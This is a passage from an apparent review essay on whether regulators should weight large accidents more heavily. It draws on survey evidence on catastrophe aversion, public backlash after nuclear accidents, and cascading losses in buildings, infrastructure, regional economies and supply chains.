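The strongest aversion to large accidents in Rheinberger and Treich's review was found among 22 high-ranking French public administrators. Hubert and colleagues (1991) asked them what chance of an accident with 100 deaths, and of one with 1,000, would be as bad as a 1 in 10 chance of an accident with 10 deaths. A risk-neutral official would answer 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, while a catastrophe-averse official would give lower probabilities. The administrators' answers indicated strong aversion.

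However, these administrators were responsible for local safety, and Rheinberger and Treich warn that they may have had other constraints in mind. An official may lose her job over one disaster but face no criticism for a hundred road deaths. If she is thinking of that, her aversion comes from a follow-on consequence of the accident, though one that affects her rather than the public.

Other groups of officials and experts do not share this attitude. Carlsson and colleagues (2012) asked Swedish administrators and members of the public about traffic accidents. The public preferred to prevent frequent accidents with single deaths. Among the administrators, roughly 40% preferred to prevent large accidents, roughly 40% small ones, and the rest had no preference. In Rheinberger's experiments, hazard experts were no more averse to large accidents than lay people were. His respondents said afterwards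 that they would hold a planner responsible for many small accidents but regarded rare large ones as random acts. An official who expects blame could therefore favour preventing either kind of accident, depending on which kind the public holds officials responsible for.

Itaoka and colleagues (2006) found aversion in choices about electricity generation, where a nuclear accident might kill between 4,000 and 20,000 people. Respondents paid attention to the number of deaths but neglected the probability of an accident. Rheinberger and Treich contrast this result with Rheinberger's study of road accidents, and suggest that people dread a rare hazard they cannot control more than an everyday one they can. But a nuclear accident also makes people think of evacuated towns and contaminated farmland, so a survey that names the technology can't easily separate dread of the accident from concern about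 its aftermath.

By contrast, Bodemer, Ruggeri and Galesic (2013), in *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks*, take it as established that people react more strongly to rare events that kill many at once than to frequent events that kill as many over a longer period. Many researchers regard this as a bias. Bodemer and colleagues simulated populations under both kinds of risk and found that sudden losses reduced the population more severely over time. They had expected the difference to be greatest when the victims were children and young adults, who would otherwise have had children of their own. If people's stronger reaction reflects this greater loss of population, they are responding to a later consequence of the deaths and need not dislike many deaths at once as such.

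These exceptions fit the replacement claim fairly well, because the French officials and the respondents in the nuclear survey could think about an accident's aftermath. The fit is loose, though, because passengers on the Underground could also imagine closed lines and public inquiries, yet they showed no aversion to large accidents.

### Numbness to large numbers

Perhaps people fail to show aversion because they cannot take in large numbers of deaths. Fetherstonehaugh and colleagues (1997) proposed this explanation and called it psychophysical numbing. Human senses respond less and less to equal increases in a stimulus, so a candle that brightens a dark room makes no visible difference in sunlight. In their experiments, people were largely insensitive to the number of lives an intervention would save when many more were at risk. On this account, an accident with 1,000 deaths feels less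 than ten times as bad as one with 100, and one would expect to measure an exponent below 1.

Fear seems to level off even earlier. In several experiments reported in *The Risks We Dread* (Galesic and Garcia-Retamero, 2012), participants rated their fear of a danger forecast to kill 10, 100 or 1,000 people in their town within a week. Among Spanish students who read about an unknown disease, average fear on a scale from 0 to 10 was 1.4 points higher for 100 deaths than for 10, but no higher for 1,000 than for 100. When the researchers asked American participants how many deaths would make them as afraid as possible, the median answer was 100. In one group of these participants, the median social circle had 77 people, and Galesic and Garcia-Retamero propose that people are especially sensitive to threats that could wipe out a group of about that size.

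They argue that this differs from numbing, which they associate with charity towards distant strangers. They also checked that people could tell the numbers apart. German participants said they would be clearly more upset by losing 1,000 euros than by losing 100. But participants rated their fear and did not have to choose between risks with the same expected deaths. Each participant in the disease experiments also rated only one death toll. Someone who saw both numbers might well report the same fear and still think 1,000 deaths much worse.

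How large a death toll seems also depends on which tolls people have seen recently. Olivola and Sagara (2009) showed participants different sets of death tolls before giving them the disease problem, and the answers changed with the set shown. They explain this by proposing that people judge a death toll against others they remember rather than on a fixed curve. An exponent estimated from one survey might therefore reflect the news respondents had seen as much as their values.

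If people understand the numbers and think that a death is equally bad in any accident, their answers support risk neutrality. If they are numb to large death tolls, many would probably disown their answers on reflection, as someone might after giving the same amount to save 2,000 lives as to save 200. The surveys don't show which explanation is right, because either would lead most people to refuse to pay extra to prevent large accidents.

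### How far the evidence reaches

All the choices about deaths were hypothetical, and few respondents had ever made a decision on behalf of a whole society. Experiments with real money avoid the first problem. Friedl and colleagues (2014) found that people pay more to insure against a loss that occurs independently of other people's losses than against one that everyone suffers together. This suggests that people mind a loss less when others share it, which agrees with most of the surveys, although losing money is very different from dying in an accident.

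People also often neglect differences between small probabilities. *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation* (Jones-Lee and Spackman, 2013) describes a British survey from 1982 in which 1,103 people said how much they would pay for safer coach travel and a safer car. Of those willing to pay something, over a third gave the same amount for a larger reduction in risk as for a smaller one, in both questions. *Human decision making in black swan situations* (Perfors and Van Dam, 2018) reports similar neglect among 519 Americans who played for points worth a small bonus. They were slightly cautious when only one option carried a tiny chance of losing everything. When both options did, most chose the one with 15 times the chance of ruin, apparently because it paid more. Whether they had 3,000 or 7,000 points to lose made little difference.

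If people treat all small probabilities alike, they may demand strict safety rules without being averse to large losses. *The Cost of Risk Aversion* (Prevaes, 2023), a Delft thesis on Dutch flood protection, supports this possibility. It found, as did most of the other studies, that people became less sensitive to additional flood losses as the losses grew. They also overweighted small probabilities and treated everything below 1 in 100 as largely the same. Including these preferences made the best flood standards about ten times stricter, mostly because of how people treated probabilities. People who ask for higher dikes may therefore be overestimating the chance of a flood.

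Rheinberger and Treich note that the same overweighting of small probabilities should have produced catastrophe aversion in the surveys about deaths, since the largest accidents are usually the least probable. It mostly did not, which suggests that some other influence, such as numbing or a concern for fairness, was stronger.

Most of the experiments involved fewer than 1,000 deaths, and the few that involved far more gave answers that are hard to take at face value. In one study by X. T. Wang and colleagues, which Shimizu and Udagawa report, the group at risk was 6 billion people, roughly everyone then alive. Of the 50 respondents who read about lives lost, 66% chose the gamble, close to the 70% who did so for a group of six. It seems unlikely that two-thirds of people would stake humanity's survival on such a gamble. More likely, they treated the question as a puzzle about fractions.

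Even reliable survey answers would not settle what a regulator ought to do. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007) compared a one in a million chance of 200 million deaths, an even chance of 400 deaths and the certainty of 200 deaths. Each has an expected loss of 200 lives. As Rheinberger and Treich report, Sunstein would give priority to the first, because losing two-thirds of the American population would do far more than a million times as much harm to society as losing 200 people. He also worried that this risk would in practice get the lowest priority, since people often neglect unlikely disasters. If most people in a survey ranked it last, that would confirm his worry but would not show that he had misjudged the harm.

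## Loss of trust and regulatory backlash after an accident

Survey questions about death tolls leave out an accident's signal value, which is how much it raises people's estimate of a technology's danger. Slovic and colleagues thought signal value was responsible for much of the harm an accident does. People who come to see a technology as more dangerous may stop using it, oppose new plants or demand stricter rules, even if nobody died in the accident. Researchers have measured some of the resulting losses.

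### How an accident changes expectations

Suppose people are 95% sure that a new kind of plant is safe, meaning it would have one serious accident every 1,000 years on average. They think there is a 5% chance that it is unsafe and would have one every 20 years. Their expected accident rate is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.00345 a year, or about one every 290 years.

Then the plant has an accident in its first year. This is 50 times as likely if the plant is unsafe, so Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence) raises the chance that it is unsafe from 5% to about 72%. People now expect an accident about every 27 years, more than ten times as often as before. This increase doesn't depend on how many people died. A bus crash has no such effect, because people already know roughly how often buses crash.

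*Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* reports two small studies of this idea. In one, 21 women rated ten accidents that differed in the number of deaths and in how much they revealed about future danger. The death toll did not predict how worried the women were or how much effort they wanted to put into preventing another such accident. In the other, 78 students rated 30 hazards. The signal value of an accident correlated at 0.92 with a combination of dread and unfamiliarity, and at 0.94 with how serious the students considered it (1 would be a perfect match).

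The second correlation is so high that the students may have treated "serious" and "a warning" as nearly the same thing. Both studies also measured opinions, and a person who says an accident is alarming may do nothing about it. Estimating an accident's consequences requires studying how people act on the news of it.

### From one accident to a whole industry

Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, described how this happens in two stages. In the first, scientists, officials, journalists, campaign groups and friends select, interpret and pass on information about the accident, and the danger may seem larger or smaller at each step. In the second, customers stay away, insurers raise their premiums and legislators write new rules. Other people then react to these responses, so the losses can reach firms that had nothing to do with the accident.

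In one of their examples, Switzerland found bacteria in Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, recalled 200 tons of it and had it burned. French producers of the same cheese were pleased at first, but then worldwide consumption fell by more than 25% for every producer, including the French. The process can also make a danger seem smaller. Kasperson and colleagues give the example of radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses and worries the public much less than it worries experts.

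A study of Sweden after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster supports the first stage. *The electoral consequences of environmental accidents* (Mehic, 2023) compared municipalities that received different amounts of radioactive fallout. After adjusting for earlier views on nuclear power, it found that voters in places with more fallout were more likely to vote for the Green Party. Opposition to nuclear power also grew in these places, mainly among people who followed local media closely. Their neighbours who didn't follow the news received the same fallout, which suggests that reporting explains the difference.

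Some of those who warn the public after an accident also profit from the warning. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, found that fossil-fuel companies gave more to US congressional campaigns after Chernobyl. Members of Congress who received more of this money became more likely to vote against nuclear power, a pattern that had not existed before the accident. Newspapers that already carried more fossil-fuel advertising published more anti-nuclear articles than other papers. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by the miners' unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power, but no more likely to speak about other public safety issues. These are correlations, but they suggest that the reaction to an accident depends partly on who stands to gain from it.

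Even within a single case, some effects can last longer than others. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* describes a study of genetically modified food by Frewer, Miles and Marsh. Worrying research findings led to a burst of media coverage, and people came to see the food as riskier and less beneficial. When the coverage declined, their fear seemed to decline too, but for at least a year they saw fewer benefits than before.

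The 1988 account has not become a method for predicting losses. Kasperson, Webler and colleagues (2022), in *The social amplification of risk framework*, call it a framework, not a theory. They report the complaint that nobody can test it and that it only describes reactions after they have happened. Other critics object that it treats the experts' estimate as the true risk and everyone else's as a distortion. The complaint about testing matters more to whether a fuller analysis of consequences can replace aversion to catastrophic risk, because an analyst has to estimate the reaction before the accident. The framework is compatible with either panic or indifference, so it can help her list factors to consider but cannot tell her how large the reaction will be.

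### Why trust may fall faster than it rises

In 1993 Slovic proposed that trust is easier to destroy than to create. An accident or a lie is a definite event that people notice and remember, while a day of safe reactor operation usually goes unnoticed. People also tend to pay more attention to bad news than to good news and to give it more weight. If he is right, one accident could destroy trust that an industry would need many years of safe operation to regain.

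To test whether trust is easier to lose than to gain, researchers gave people 45 statements about a nuclear plant, such as that it kept good records or poor ones, and asked how much each would change their trust in the managers. *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (Eiser and White, 2006) reports a reanalysis of the answers, in which bad news lowered trust by an average of 4.73 and good news raised it by 3.07, on a scale that ran to 7 in either direction. *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2004) reports the same pattern among 396 people in Britain asked about genetically modified food.

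However, many people already disliked both nuclear power and modified food, and people more readily believe news that fits their existing views. Eiser and White describe an experiment that separates the two explanations. The researchers made up twelve events, six good and six bad, and told participants that they had happened in either the nuclear industry or the pharmaceutical industry, which people viewed more favourably. Bad news had a larger effect than good news for the nuclear industry, but the reverse was true for the pharmaceutical industry. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) also reports that people's existing trust in an industry influenced how they took the news. The same accident may therefore reduce trust far more in an industry that people already distrust than in one they trust.

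Reactions to the Chernobyl disaster were milder than Slovic's account would suggest. Eiser and two colleagues had sent out a survey about nuclear power shortly before the accident, and they questioned the same people again afterwards. Opposition had grown, both to new plants and to an existing plant about 16 km from the respondents. But the change was modest, and people's earlier attitudes still predicted their later ones well.

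Trust also depends on whether the news is about a single event or a policy covering many events. The table gives the average change in trust from statements about nuclear plants in two datasets that Eiser and White describe.

| Statement | Slovic's data (scale to 7) | Later study (scale to 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Good event | +2.50 | +0.83 |
| Good policy | +3.64 | +1.69 |
| Bad event | −5.10 | −1.55 |
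| Bad policy | −4.35 | −1.68 |

In the later study, a good policy raised trust slightly more than a bad event lowered it, so a company that adopts a convincing safety policy after an accident might recover much of the trust it lost. In Slovic's data, the policy offsets less of the loss, and people in both studies were only imagining how they would react. If the effect is real, a full analysis can put a value on such a policy, but a fixed aversion factor can't, for the same reason it gave no value to the emergency credit.

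A loss of trust is also not yet a loss of money or lives. Siegrist (2021), in *Trust and Risk Perception*, concludes that the importance of trust varies by hazard, and that most studies use surveys, which provide little evidence about causes. In *Understanding public trust in information about interim nuclear waste storage*, for example, people who trusted the authorities' information were more willing to accept a store for nuclear waste, but they may have trusted the information because they already accepted the store. Better evidence comes from what people, companies and governments did after accidents.

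### Three Mile Island and Ginna

On 28 March 1979 one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, cite official reports that the accident injured nobody and that people in the Harrisburg area received an average dose of 1.7 millirem, less than they would get from two days of natural background radiation. Faure and Skogh (1992) put the direct costs at between $1 billion and $3 billion over the first decade.

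The reaction cost much more, according to Kasperson and colleagues, who cite stricter regulation, reduced operation of reactors worldwide and greater public opposition to nuclear power. The clearest example is the second reactor at the site, which the accident had not damaged. According to Physics Today, its owners did not restart it until 1985, and it later supplied more than 800,000 homes. The six years of lost electricity were due to the reaction alone.

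A later accident at the Ginna nuclear plant, near Rochester in New York State, had no comparable effect. In January 1982 a steam generator tube burst and some radioactive steam escaped. Nobody died there either, and the plant was running again within months. Two reactor accidents without deaths can therefore have very different consequences, but these two differed in ways that may explain why. Ginna's core did not melt, and the emergency ended sooner. At Three Mile Island, the public heard for days that a hydrogen bubble might explode inside the reactor. American utilities had also stopped ordering reactors before the Ginna accident, so there were no new orders for it to discourage.

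Poberejsky and Gex estimated that the United States could have had about 200 more reactors without the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. They used a synthetic control, a method that combines data from other countries into an artificial United States whose reactor construction matches the real country's before the accident. They then compared construction in the two after the accident.

The method attributes to the accident anything that later slowed construction in the United States but not in the comparison countries. Hultman and Koomey (2013) warn against blaming too much on the accident, because 40% of all US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before it, and the industry already had serious problems with cost and competition. Poberejsky and Gex reply that more cancellations came between 1979 and 1984. From 1980 to 1984, utilities abandoned 32 reactors that were already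 under construction, compared with three before the accident. This is good evidence that conditions got worse, but it doesn't show how much of the change came from the accident, since Poberejsky and Gex themselves say that demand for electricity was growing too slowly for all the planned plants.

Their estimate of the harm is less reliable still. They calculate that nuclear power would have prevented 2.3 million early deaths from air pollution, but they also assume that uninterrupted research would have made reactors about three times as powerful. Nuclear plants would then supply 94% of today's American grid, compared with the actual 18%. A regulator could accept that the accident stopped many reactors and still find these figures far too high.

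### Nuclear power after Chernobyl and Fukushima

Makarin and colleagues instead attribute the worldwide slowdown to Chernobyl. They found that growth in the number of nuclear plants fell immediately after 1986 and never recovered, mostly in democracies. They then used satellite data to estimate how much each plant reduces air pollution, and calculated how much the extra pollution shortened lives. Their preliminary estimate is that the decline led to the loss of 318 million years of life, 141 million of them in the United States. By comparison, they estimate that the emergency response and later decontamination cost $68 billion.

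The total depends mainly on how many plants were never built. Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives* reports that the three economists extrapolated from the earlier growth in construction to get 389 plants, each of which would have saved more than 800,000 years of life. If other causes, such as rising construction costs, would have prevented half of these plants anyway, the loss due to Chernobyl is about half as large. Makarin and colleagues caution against taking the estimate literally and say they could not quantify the benefit of having fewer reactors that might melt down.

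The American part of their estimate also overlaps with that of Poberejsky and Gex. One team attributes the missing American reactors to an accident in 1979 and the other to an accident in 1986, so adding the two losses would count some reactors twice. The direction of the effect is more credible than its size. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* cites a 2010 National Research Council study, which found that replacing all 104 US reactors with coal plants in 2005 would have caused thousands of extra deaths a year.

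Fukushima offers better evidence because governments closed reactors that were already running, so researchers did not have to guess how many reactors countries would otherwise have built. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami disabled the Japanese plant's cooling system, and three reactors melted down. Within three days Germany cancelled plans to let its reactors run longer, and three months later it committed to closing them all by 2022.

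Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) used hourly data to estimate how each German power plant would have operated without the nuclear closures. They found that fossil fuels replaced much of the lost nuclear power, and put the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths due to air pollution. No German reactor had failed, so this entire cost came from the reaction to an accident elsewhere. The estimate doesn't include the value of avoiding an accident in Germany, but Jarvis and colleagues concluded that policymakers would have had to greatly overestimate that risk to think the closures worthwhile.

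In Japan, where all the remaining reactors stopped within about a year, researchers found that the loss of electricity caused deaths. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) compared regions where electricity prices rose by different amounts. Where prices rose more, people used less electricity and more of them died in very cold weather. They estimated that the higher prices killed more people than the accident did. In *Energy Saving May Kill*, He and Tanaka (2023) compared regions with different government targets for saving electricity. They found that the electricity-saving campaigns also increased deaths, especially on very hot days, mainly because people used less air conditioning.

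### Driving after September 11 and a modelled attack

Fear can also cause deaths without any government decision. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, some Americans drove instead of flying, although driving is much more dangerous over the same distance. Gigerenzer (2006) compared fatal crashes in the following year with the average for earlier years, and estimated that about 1,500 people died because they had avoided planes. Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2009) also allowed for weather, road conditions and longer trends, and estimated up to 2,300 deaths. The attacks themselves killed nearly 3,000 people, so driving instead of flying may have added between half and three-quarters as many deaths.

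Neither method shows directly why any particular driver was on the road. Su and colleagues (2009) found that impaired driving and traffic deaths rose in the region near the attacks, and attributed this to stress. Deaths from stress would be follow-on consequences too, but persuading people to fly again would not prevent them. A separate question is whether regulators should count harm that people bring on themselves by misjudging a risk.

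A model can separate the effects of physical damage from those of fear more cleanly than the historical record can. Giesecke and colleagues (2012) modelled an attack on central Los Angeles with a conventional bomb that spreads radioactive material. It would kill few people and destroy few buildings, but businesses would have to close for a time. The researchers used a national survey to estimate how much extra pay workers would want before returning to the area, how much more investors would expect to earn and how large a discount customers would demand. They modelled the physical losses and these changes in behaviour separately, and found that the changes in behaviour could reduce the region's output by much more because they lasted much longer.

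Since nobody has carried out such an attack, these figures depend on what people said they would do. Eiser's survey before and after Chernobyl is a reason for caution, because attitudes changed less than one might have expected. But unlike a historical estimate, the model could help a city find out in advance whether faster decontamination or better public information would save more.

### Losses that do not follow the death toll

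The power model gives Three Mile Island and Ginna the same social cost of zero, because *N* is 0 for both and 0^α is 0 for every exponent above 1. Adding a fixed amount for every reactor accident would still leave the two equal. The comparison therefore supports Slovic and colleagues' objection to rules based only on *N*.

The number of deaths probably still affects the reaction. Far fewer people would probably have avoided flying if the September 11 hijackers had killed nobody. A regulator who knows the kind of accident, the industry's reputation and the number of deaths can probably predict the reaction better than one who knows only the first two. But a factor based on average reactions would be least reliable for new technologies, whose accidents tend to have the highest signal value.

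These findings only partly support replacing catastrophe aversion with a fuller analysis of consequences. They are strong evidence that an accident's follow-on consequences can far exceed its direct ones, which supports the recommendation to count them, but weaker evidence that catastrophe aversion reflects those consequences. If fear and backlash explained the aversion, people should be most averse to accidents that surprise them, including small ones, whereas catastrophe aversion concerns how many people die at once.

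### Reforms that prevent later accidents

The reaction to an accident can also save lives. Suppose an accident kills one person and the public reaction does as much harm as 200 deaths. The reaction includes a new safety rule that lowers the yearly chance of a different accident, which would kill 500 people, from 2% to 1% for the next 30 years. The rule prevents 0.01 × 500 × 30 = 150 deaths on average. An analyst who leaves out this benefit would put the harm from the small accident at the equivalent of 201 deaths, when the net harm is 51.

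If the rule lowered the chance from 4% to 2%, it would prevent 300 deaths, and the accident would appear to save 99 lives on balance. Letting the accident happen would still be a mistake, because the regulator could adopt the rule without an accident. Once she has done so, preventing the accident would save the full 201 lives. The rule therefore counts as a benefit of the accident only if nobody would have adopted it otherwise.

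There is some evidence that reforms after nuclear accidents worked. Makarin and colleagues report that, after Chernobyl, engineers studied all the other reactors of the same design and corrected the faults that had contributed to the disaster. In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2017) found that nuclear accidents costing more than $20 million became significantly less frequent per reactor after Chernobyl. The typical cost of these accidents also fell by a factor of about 3.5 after Three Mile Island, though a few enormous accidents came to dominate the total. Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 events combined.

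The timing fits the idea that people learned from the accidents, though reactors might also have become safer as operators gained experience. The costs suggest that any reforms were better at preventing ordinary failures than the worst ones. That matters for the calculation because preventing a hundred minor leaks may save fewer lives than preventing a single Chernobyl.

Other reactions seem to have made nuclear power more dangerous. Kasperson and colleagues note that after Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, although stopping and starting are by far the riskiest phases of operation. Makarin and colleagues found that after Chernobyl, democracies built few new plants and kept old ones running beyond their planned retirement. Incident reports show that these older plants are more likely to have accidents. People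 who opposed new reactors for fear of another disaster may therefore have been left living near less safe ones.

Even useful reforms may not last. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes how the accident led to more regulation and stronger enforcement, which a Republican Congress attacked in the 1990s. In the example, the new rule prevents 150 deaths only if it stays in force for all 30 years. If a later government repeals it after 15, it prevents 75, and the accident's net death toll rises from 51 to 126.

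## Cascading failure and financial distress

An accident can cause large later losses even if nobody changes their mind about the danger. When a column in a building breaks, its load shifts to the columns beside it, which may break too. A company that loses its cash in a fire may have to cancel research that would have paid for itself. These later losses justify giving large accidents extra weight only if they grow faster than the direct loss, and whether they do varies from one system to another.

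### Buildings and the robustness index

Suppose four columns share the weight of a 120-tonne roof, 30 tonnes each, and each can bear 50 tonnes. If one breaks, the other three carry 40 tonnes each and the roof stays up. If a second breaks, the last two would have to carry 60 tonnes each, so the roof falls and the owner loses the whole building rather than just another column. If each column could bear only 35 tonnes, the first break would have brought down the roof.

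In *On the assessment of robustness* (2008), Baker, Schubert and Faber proposed an index for this difference. They divide the direct risk, which is the expected loss from the initial damage, by the total of direct and indirect risk:

robustness index = direct risk / (direct risk + indirect risk).

The index is 1 if the initial damage never leads to anything worse, and close to 0 if almost all the expected loss comes from its consequences. For damage that has already happened, the index is the direct loss divided by the expected total loss, which is the direct loss plus the probability of the indirect loss times its size.

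Suppose a broken column costs $2 million to repair, and a collapse would cost another $200 million. In a redundant building, where the other columns have spare strength, the chance of collapse after the first break might be 0.1%. The expected indirect loss is then $0.2 million and the index is 2/2.2, or 0.91. In a fragile building with a 20% chance of collapse, the expected indirect loss is $40 million and the index is 2/42, or about 0.05.

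The inverse of the fraction is the multiplier an analyst would need if she recorded only direct losses. It is 1.1 for the redundant building and 21 for the fragile one, although their direct losses are the same.

However, the index is a poor guide to choosing a building because it is a ratio. If the owner of the fragile building halves the chance that a column breaks, she halves her risk, but the index stays at 0.05. If she installs columns that cost twice as much to repair, the index rises to 0.09 even though her expected loss has increased.

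In a 2009 draft, JCSS applied the index to a hypothetical 40-storey steel building after an explosion. The initial damage cost 2%, 5% or 10% of the price of rebuilding, depending on how many storeys had broken columns. The draft based the cost of a collapse on an estimate by Faber, Kübler and two colleagues (2004) that the destruction of the World Trade Center cost at least 7.6 times as much as rebuilding the towers. The further loss from a collapse is then 379, 151 or 75 times the cost of the initial damage. This ratio falls as the initial damage grows because a collapse costs much the same whatever started it.

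Follow-on losses would grow faster than the direct loss here only if the chance of collapse rose more than fivefold as the damage went from 2% to 10%. If that chance only tripled, from 1% to 3%, the right multiplier would fall from 4.8 to about 3.3. In the JCSS calculations for an explosion three times as strong as the one in the design rules, the lowest index came from broken columns on the ground storey alone, which was the cheapest initial damage.

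The calculations also show that ductile columns, which bend but keep carrying their load, made the building more robust than brittle ones. Most of the gain came from making brittle columns partly ductile, and perfect ductility added little more, so a designer could usefully spend money on partial ductility.

### Power, water and communications

Failures can also pass back and forth between systems. Power grids need communication networks for monitoring and control, and communication networks need power. In *Dynamics of critical cascades in interdependent networks*, Dilmoney, Gross and colleagues (2025) studied an idealised pair of networks in which each node depends on a partner in the other. When a node fails, it cuts off some of its neighbours, which fail as well. The partners of all these nodes then fail in the second network and cut off more nodes there, whose partners in the first network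 fail in turn.

A single network shrinks gradually as it loses nodes, whereas two interdependent networks collapse abruptly once the damage passes a critical point. At that point, each failure causes one more on average. If the cascade happens to last, it makes the networks more fragile, so each failure starts to cause more than one other and both networks collapse.

There is a strong case for giving large failures extra weight when networks have plenty of slack, because a small failure soon dies out, while one large enough to push the networks past the critical point destroys them. But for networks already at the critical point, the formula that Dilmoney and colleagues derived implies that if an initial failure of some size has a 10% chance of causing a collapse, one twice as large has a 20% chance, one five times as large about 49%, and one ten times as large about 85%. The expected follow-on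 loss grows at first in proportion to the initial failure and then more slowly. A planner who counted this loss in full would therefore give large failures no more weight per node than small ones, and would give the largest less.

Real infrastructure differs from these random networks. According to *Persistent Geospatial Outage Scenario Construction for Interdependent Infrastructure Simulation* (2026), models based only on the pattern of connections can mislead, because failures also spread through how people operate the equipment.

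In *Infrastructure failure cascades quintuple risk of storm and flood-induced service disruptions*, Mühlhofer, Bresch and Koks (2024) simulated 700 historic floods and tropical cyclones in 30 countries. Cascades accounted for 64% to 89% of the disruption to services such as power and healthcare, so total disruption was about three to nine times what direct damage alone would have caused. In nearly three out of four events, the disruption spread beyond the area hit by the storm or flood. An analysis that leaves out cascades will therefore badly underestimate the disruption from storms and floods in general, though it won't necessarily underestimate the largest ones more than the rest.

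Knowing where cascades start helps planners decide what to protect. Diakakis, Besiou and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme flood and storm impacts propagation*, found that energy, water and transport repeatedly set off failures in other services. *Modeling and solving cascading failures across interdependent infrastructure systems* (2024) describes a way to search for the combination of assets whose failure would most harm a network's service, using anonymised data that Argonne National Laboratory collected in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria. The worst combination may not include the most expensive assets, so a planner who weighted each asset by its own repair cost could easily protect the wrong ones.

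### Rebuilding after a disaster

The reason losses accelerate is clearer in regional economies, where builders can do only so much work in a year. Suppose a region can repair $10 billion of damage a year, and every $1 billion still unrepaired costs it $100 million a year in lost production. A storm that does $10 billion of damage takes a year to repair. An average of $5 billion is unrepaired during that year, so the region loses $0.5 billion of production. A storm that does $100 billion of damage takes ten years to repair, with an average of $50 billion unrepaired, so the region loses $50 billion of production. Ten times as much damage therefore leads to a hundred times as much lost production. If builders from elsewhere doubled the rate of repair after the larger storm, the region would lose $25 billion less production, even though the storm did the same damage.

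*An Adaptive Regional Input‐Output Model* (Hallegatte, 2008) models this kind of process for Louisiana after Hurricane Katrina. An input-output model records how much each industry buys from every other, so it can trace how lost production in one industry leaves others short of supplies or customers. Hallegatte's version adds limits on production and lets businesses adapt, for instance by finding other suppliers. It put Katrina's direct losses at $107 billion and total losses at $149 billion, about 1.4 times as much.

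Hallegatte then ran the model for smaller and larger disasters in the same state. Total losses grew disproportionately once direct losses passed $50 billion, and they were twice the direct losses when those exceeded $200 billion. Between Katrina and a $200 billion disaster, the total grew roughly as the direct loss to the power of 1.6, a higher exponent than Okrent and Griesmeyer's 1.2. Below $50 billion the exponent would be close to 1. The results depended most on the assumptions about how far the construction industry could expand its output and how quickly the economy adapted.

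This is some of the best support for the premise that follow-on losses grow faster than direct ones, and engineers can check the explanation behind it. But the model matches the data on one hurricane, and the figures for larger disasters are extrapolations. The figures also measure financial losses, and a storm that destroys $200 billion of property may kill very few people if the authorities evacuate the area in time. So a regulator can't simply apply the exponent of 1.6 to the number of deaths.

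Stocks of parts and materials can delay these losses. Hallegatte's later model, in *Modeling the Role of Inventories and Heterogeneity* (2014), included inventories along with production bottlenecks and scarce inputs. A factory with three weeks of parts loses nothing if its supplier reopens after two weeks, but is idle for a week or more if the supplier stays shut for a month. Its losses depend on how long the supplier is closed, which depends on both the damage and the queue for repairs.

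### Supply chains after the 2011 earthquake

Japan's March 2011 earthquake let economists measure how losses spread between firms. The four worst-affected prefectures produced only 4.6% of the country's output, so most Japanese firms suffered no direct damage. Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020), in *Supply Chain Disruptions*, used a credit agency's records of who bought from whom, covering about half of all Japanese firms. They compared the sales of firms with close links to the disaster area with those of firms further away in the supply network.

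| Link to firms in the disaster area | Fall in sales growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Customers | 3.8 |
| Suppliers | 3.1 |
| Customers of customers | 2.8 |
| Suppliers of suppliers | 2.1 |

The losses shrank slowly with distance, so an analyst who stopped at direct customers and suppliers would miss a good part of them. Carvalho and colleagues used a model of the whole economy to estimate that the disaster lowered Japan's growth by 0.47 percentage points in the following year. Without links between firms inside and outside the disaster area, the figure would have been 0.21, so these links more than doubled the loss.

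Supply chain disruption was not the only reason production fell. Schnell and Weinstein (2012) compared the disaster with the 1995 Kobe earthquake and attributed the longer industrial slump after 2011 to the large and lasting drop in energy output. Some of that drop came from the shutdown of undamaged reactors after Fukushima, so separate estimates of the production lost to supply chain disruption and to reactor closures may overlap.

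One earthquake also can't show how losses grow with the size of a disaster. When Carvalho and colleagues applied their model to possible earthquakes in the Tokai region, they found a more than 50% chance over 30 years of an earthquake that would lower growth by 0.48 percentage points, and a more than 10% chance of a loss of up to 2.17 points. They attributed the potentially much larger losses to the region's position as a hub of Japanese manufacturing. Where a disaster strikes may matter as much as its size. The kind of goods that stop arriving also matters. Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016) found that losses in the United States spread to a customer's other suppliers only when the missing goods were hard to replace.

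### Why a company hedges when its owners do not mind risk

Economists have gone furthest in explaining apparent risk aversion by later costs when studying companies. Many companies hedge, which means paying banks or insurers to reduce their risks. This used to puzzle finance specialists, because a large company's shareholders can spread their risk themselves, and usually do, by holding small stakes in many companies. Before fees, gains from hedging equal losses on average, so hedging seemed to do nothing for these shareholders.

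Froot, Scharfstein and Stein (1993), in *Risk Management*, explained hedging without assuming that anyone dislikes risk. They observed that money from outside investors often costs a company more than money it has earned itself. A company that runs short of cash may therefore give up good investments, and a hedge is valuable if it prevents that.

Their follow-up article, *A Framework for Risk Management* (1994), illustrates this with an imaginary drug company, Omega, which sells half its products abroad. Its cash flow will be $100 million if the dollar rises, $200 million if it stays stable and $300 million if it falls, each equally likely. Omega can't borrow and doesn't want to issue shares, so it has to pay for research out of this cash. Spending $100 million on research brings in $160 million in later years (in today's money), spending $200 million brings in $290 million, and spending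 $300 million brings in $360 million. The best budget is $200 million, because the next $100 million would bring in only $70 million more.

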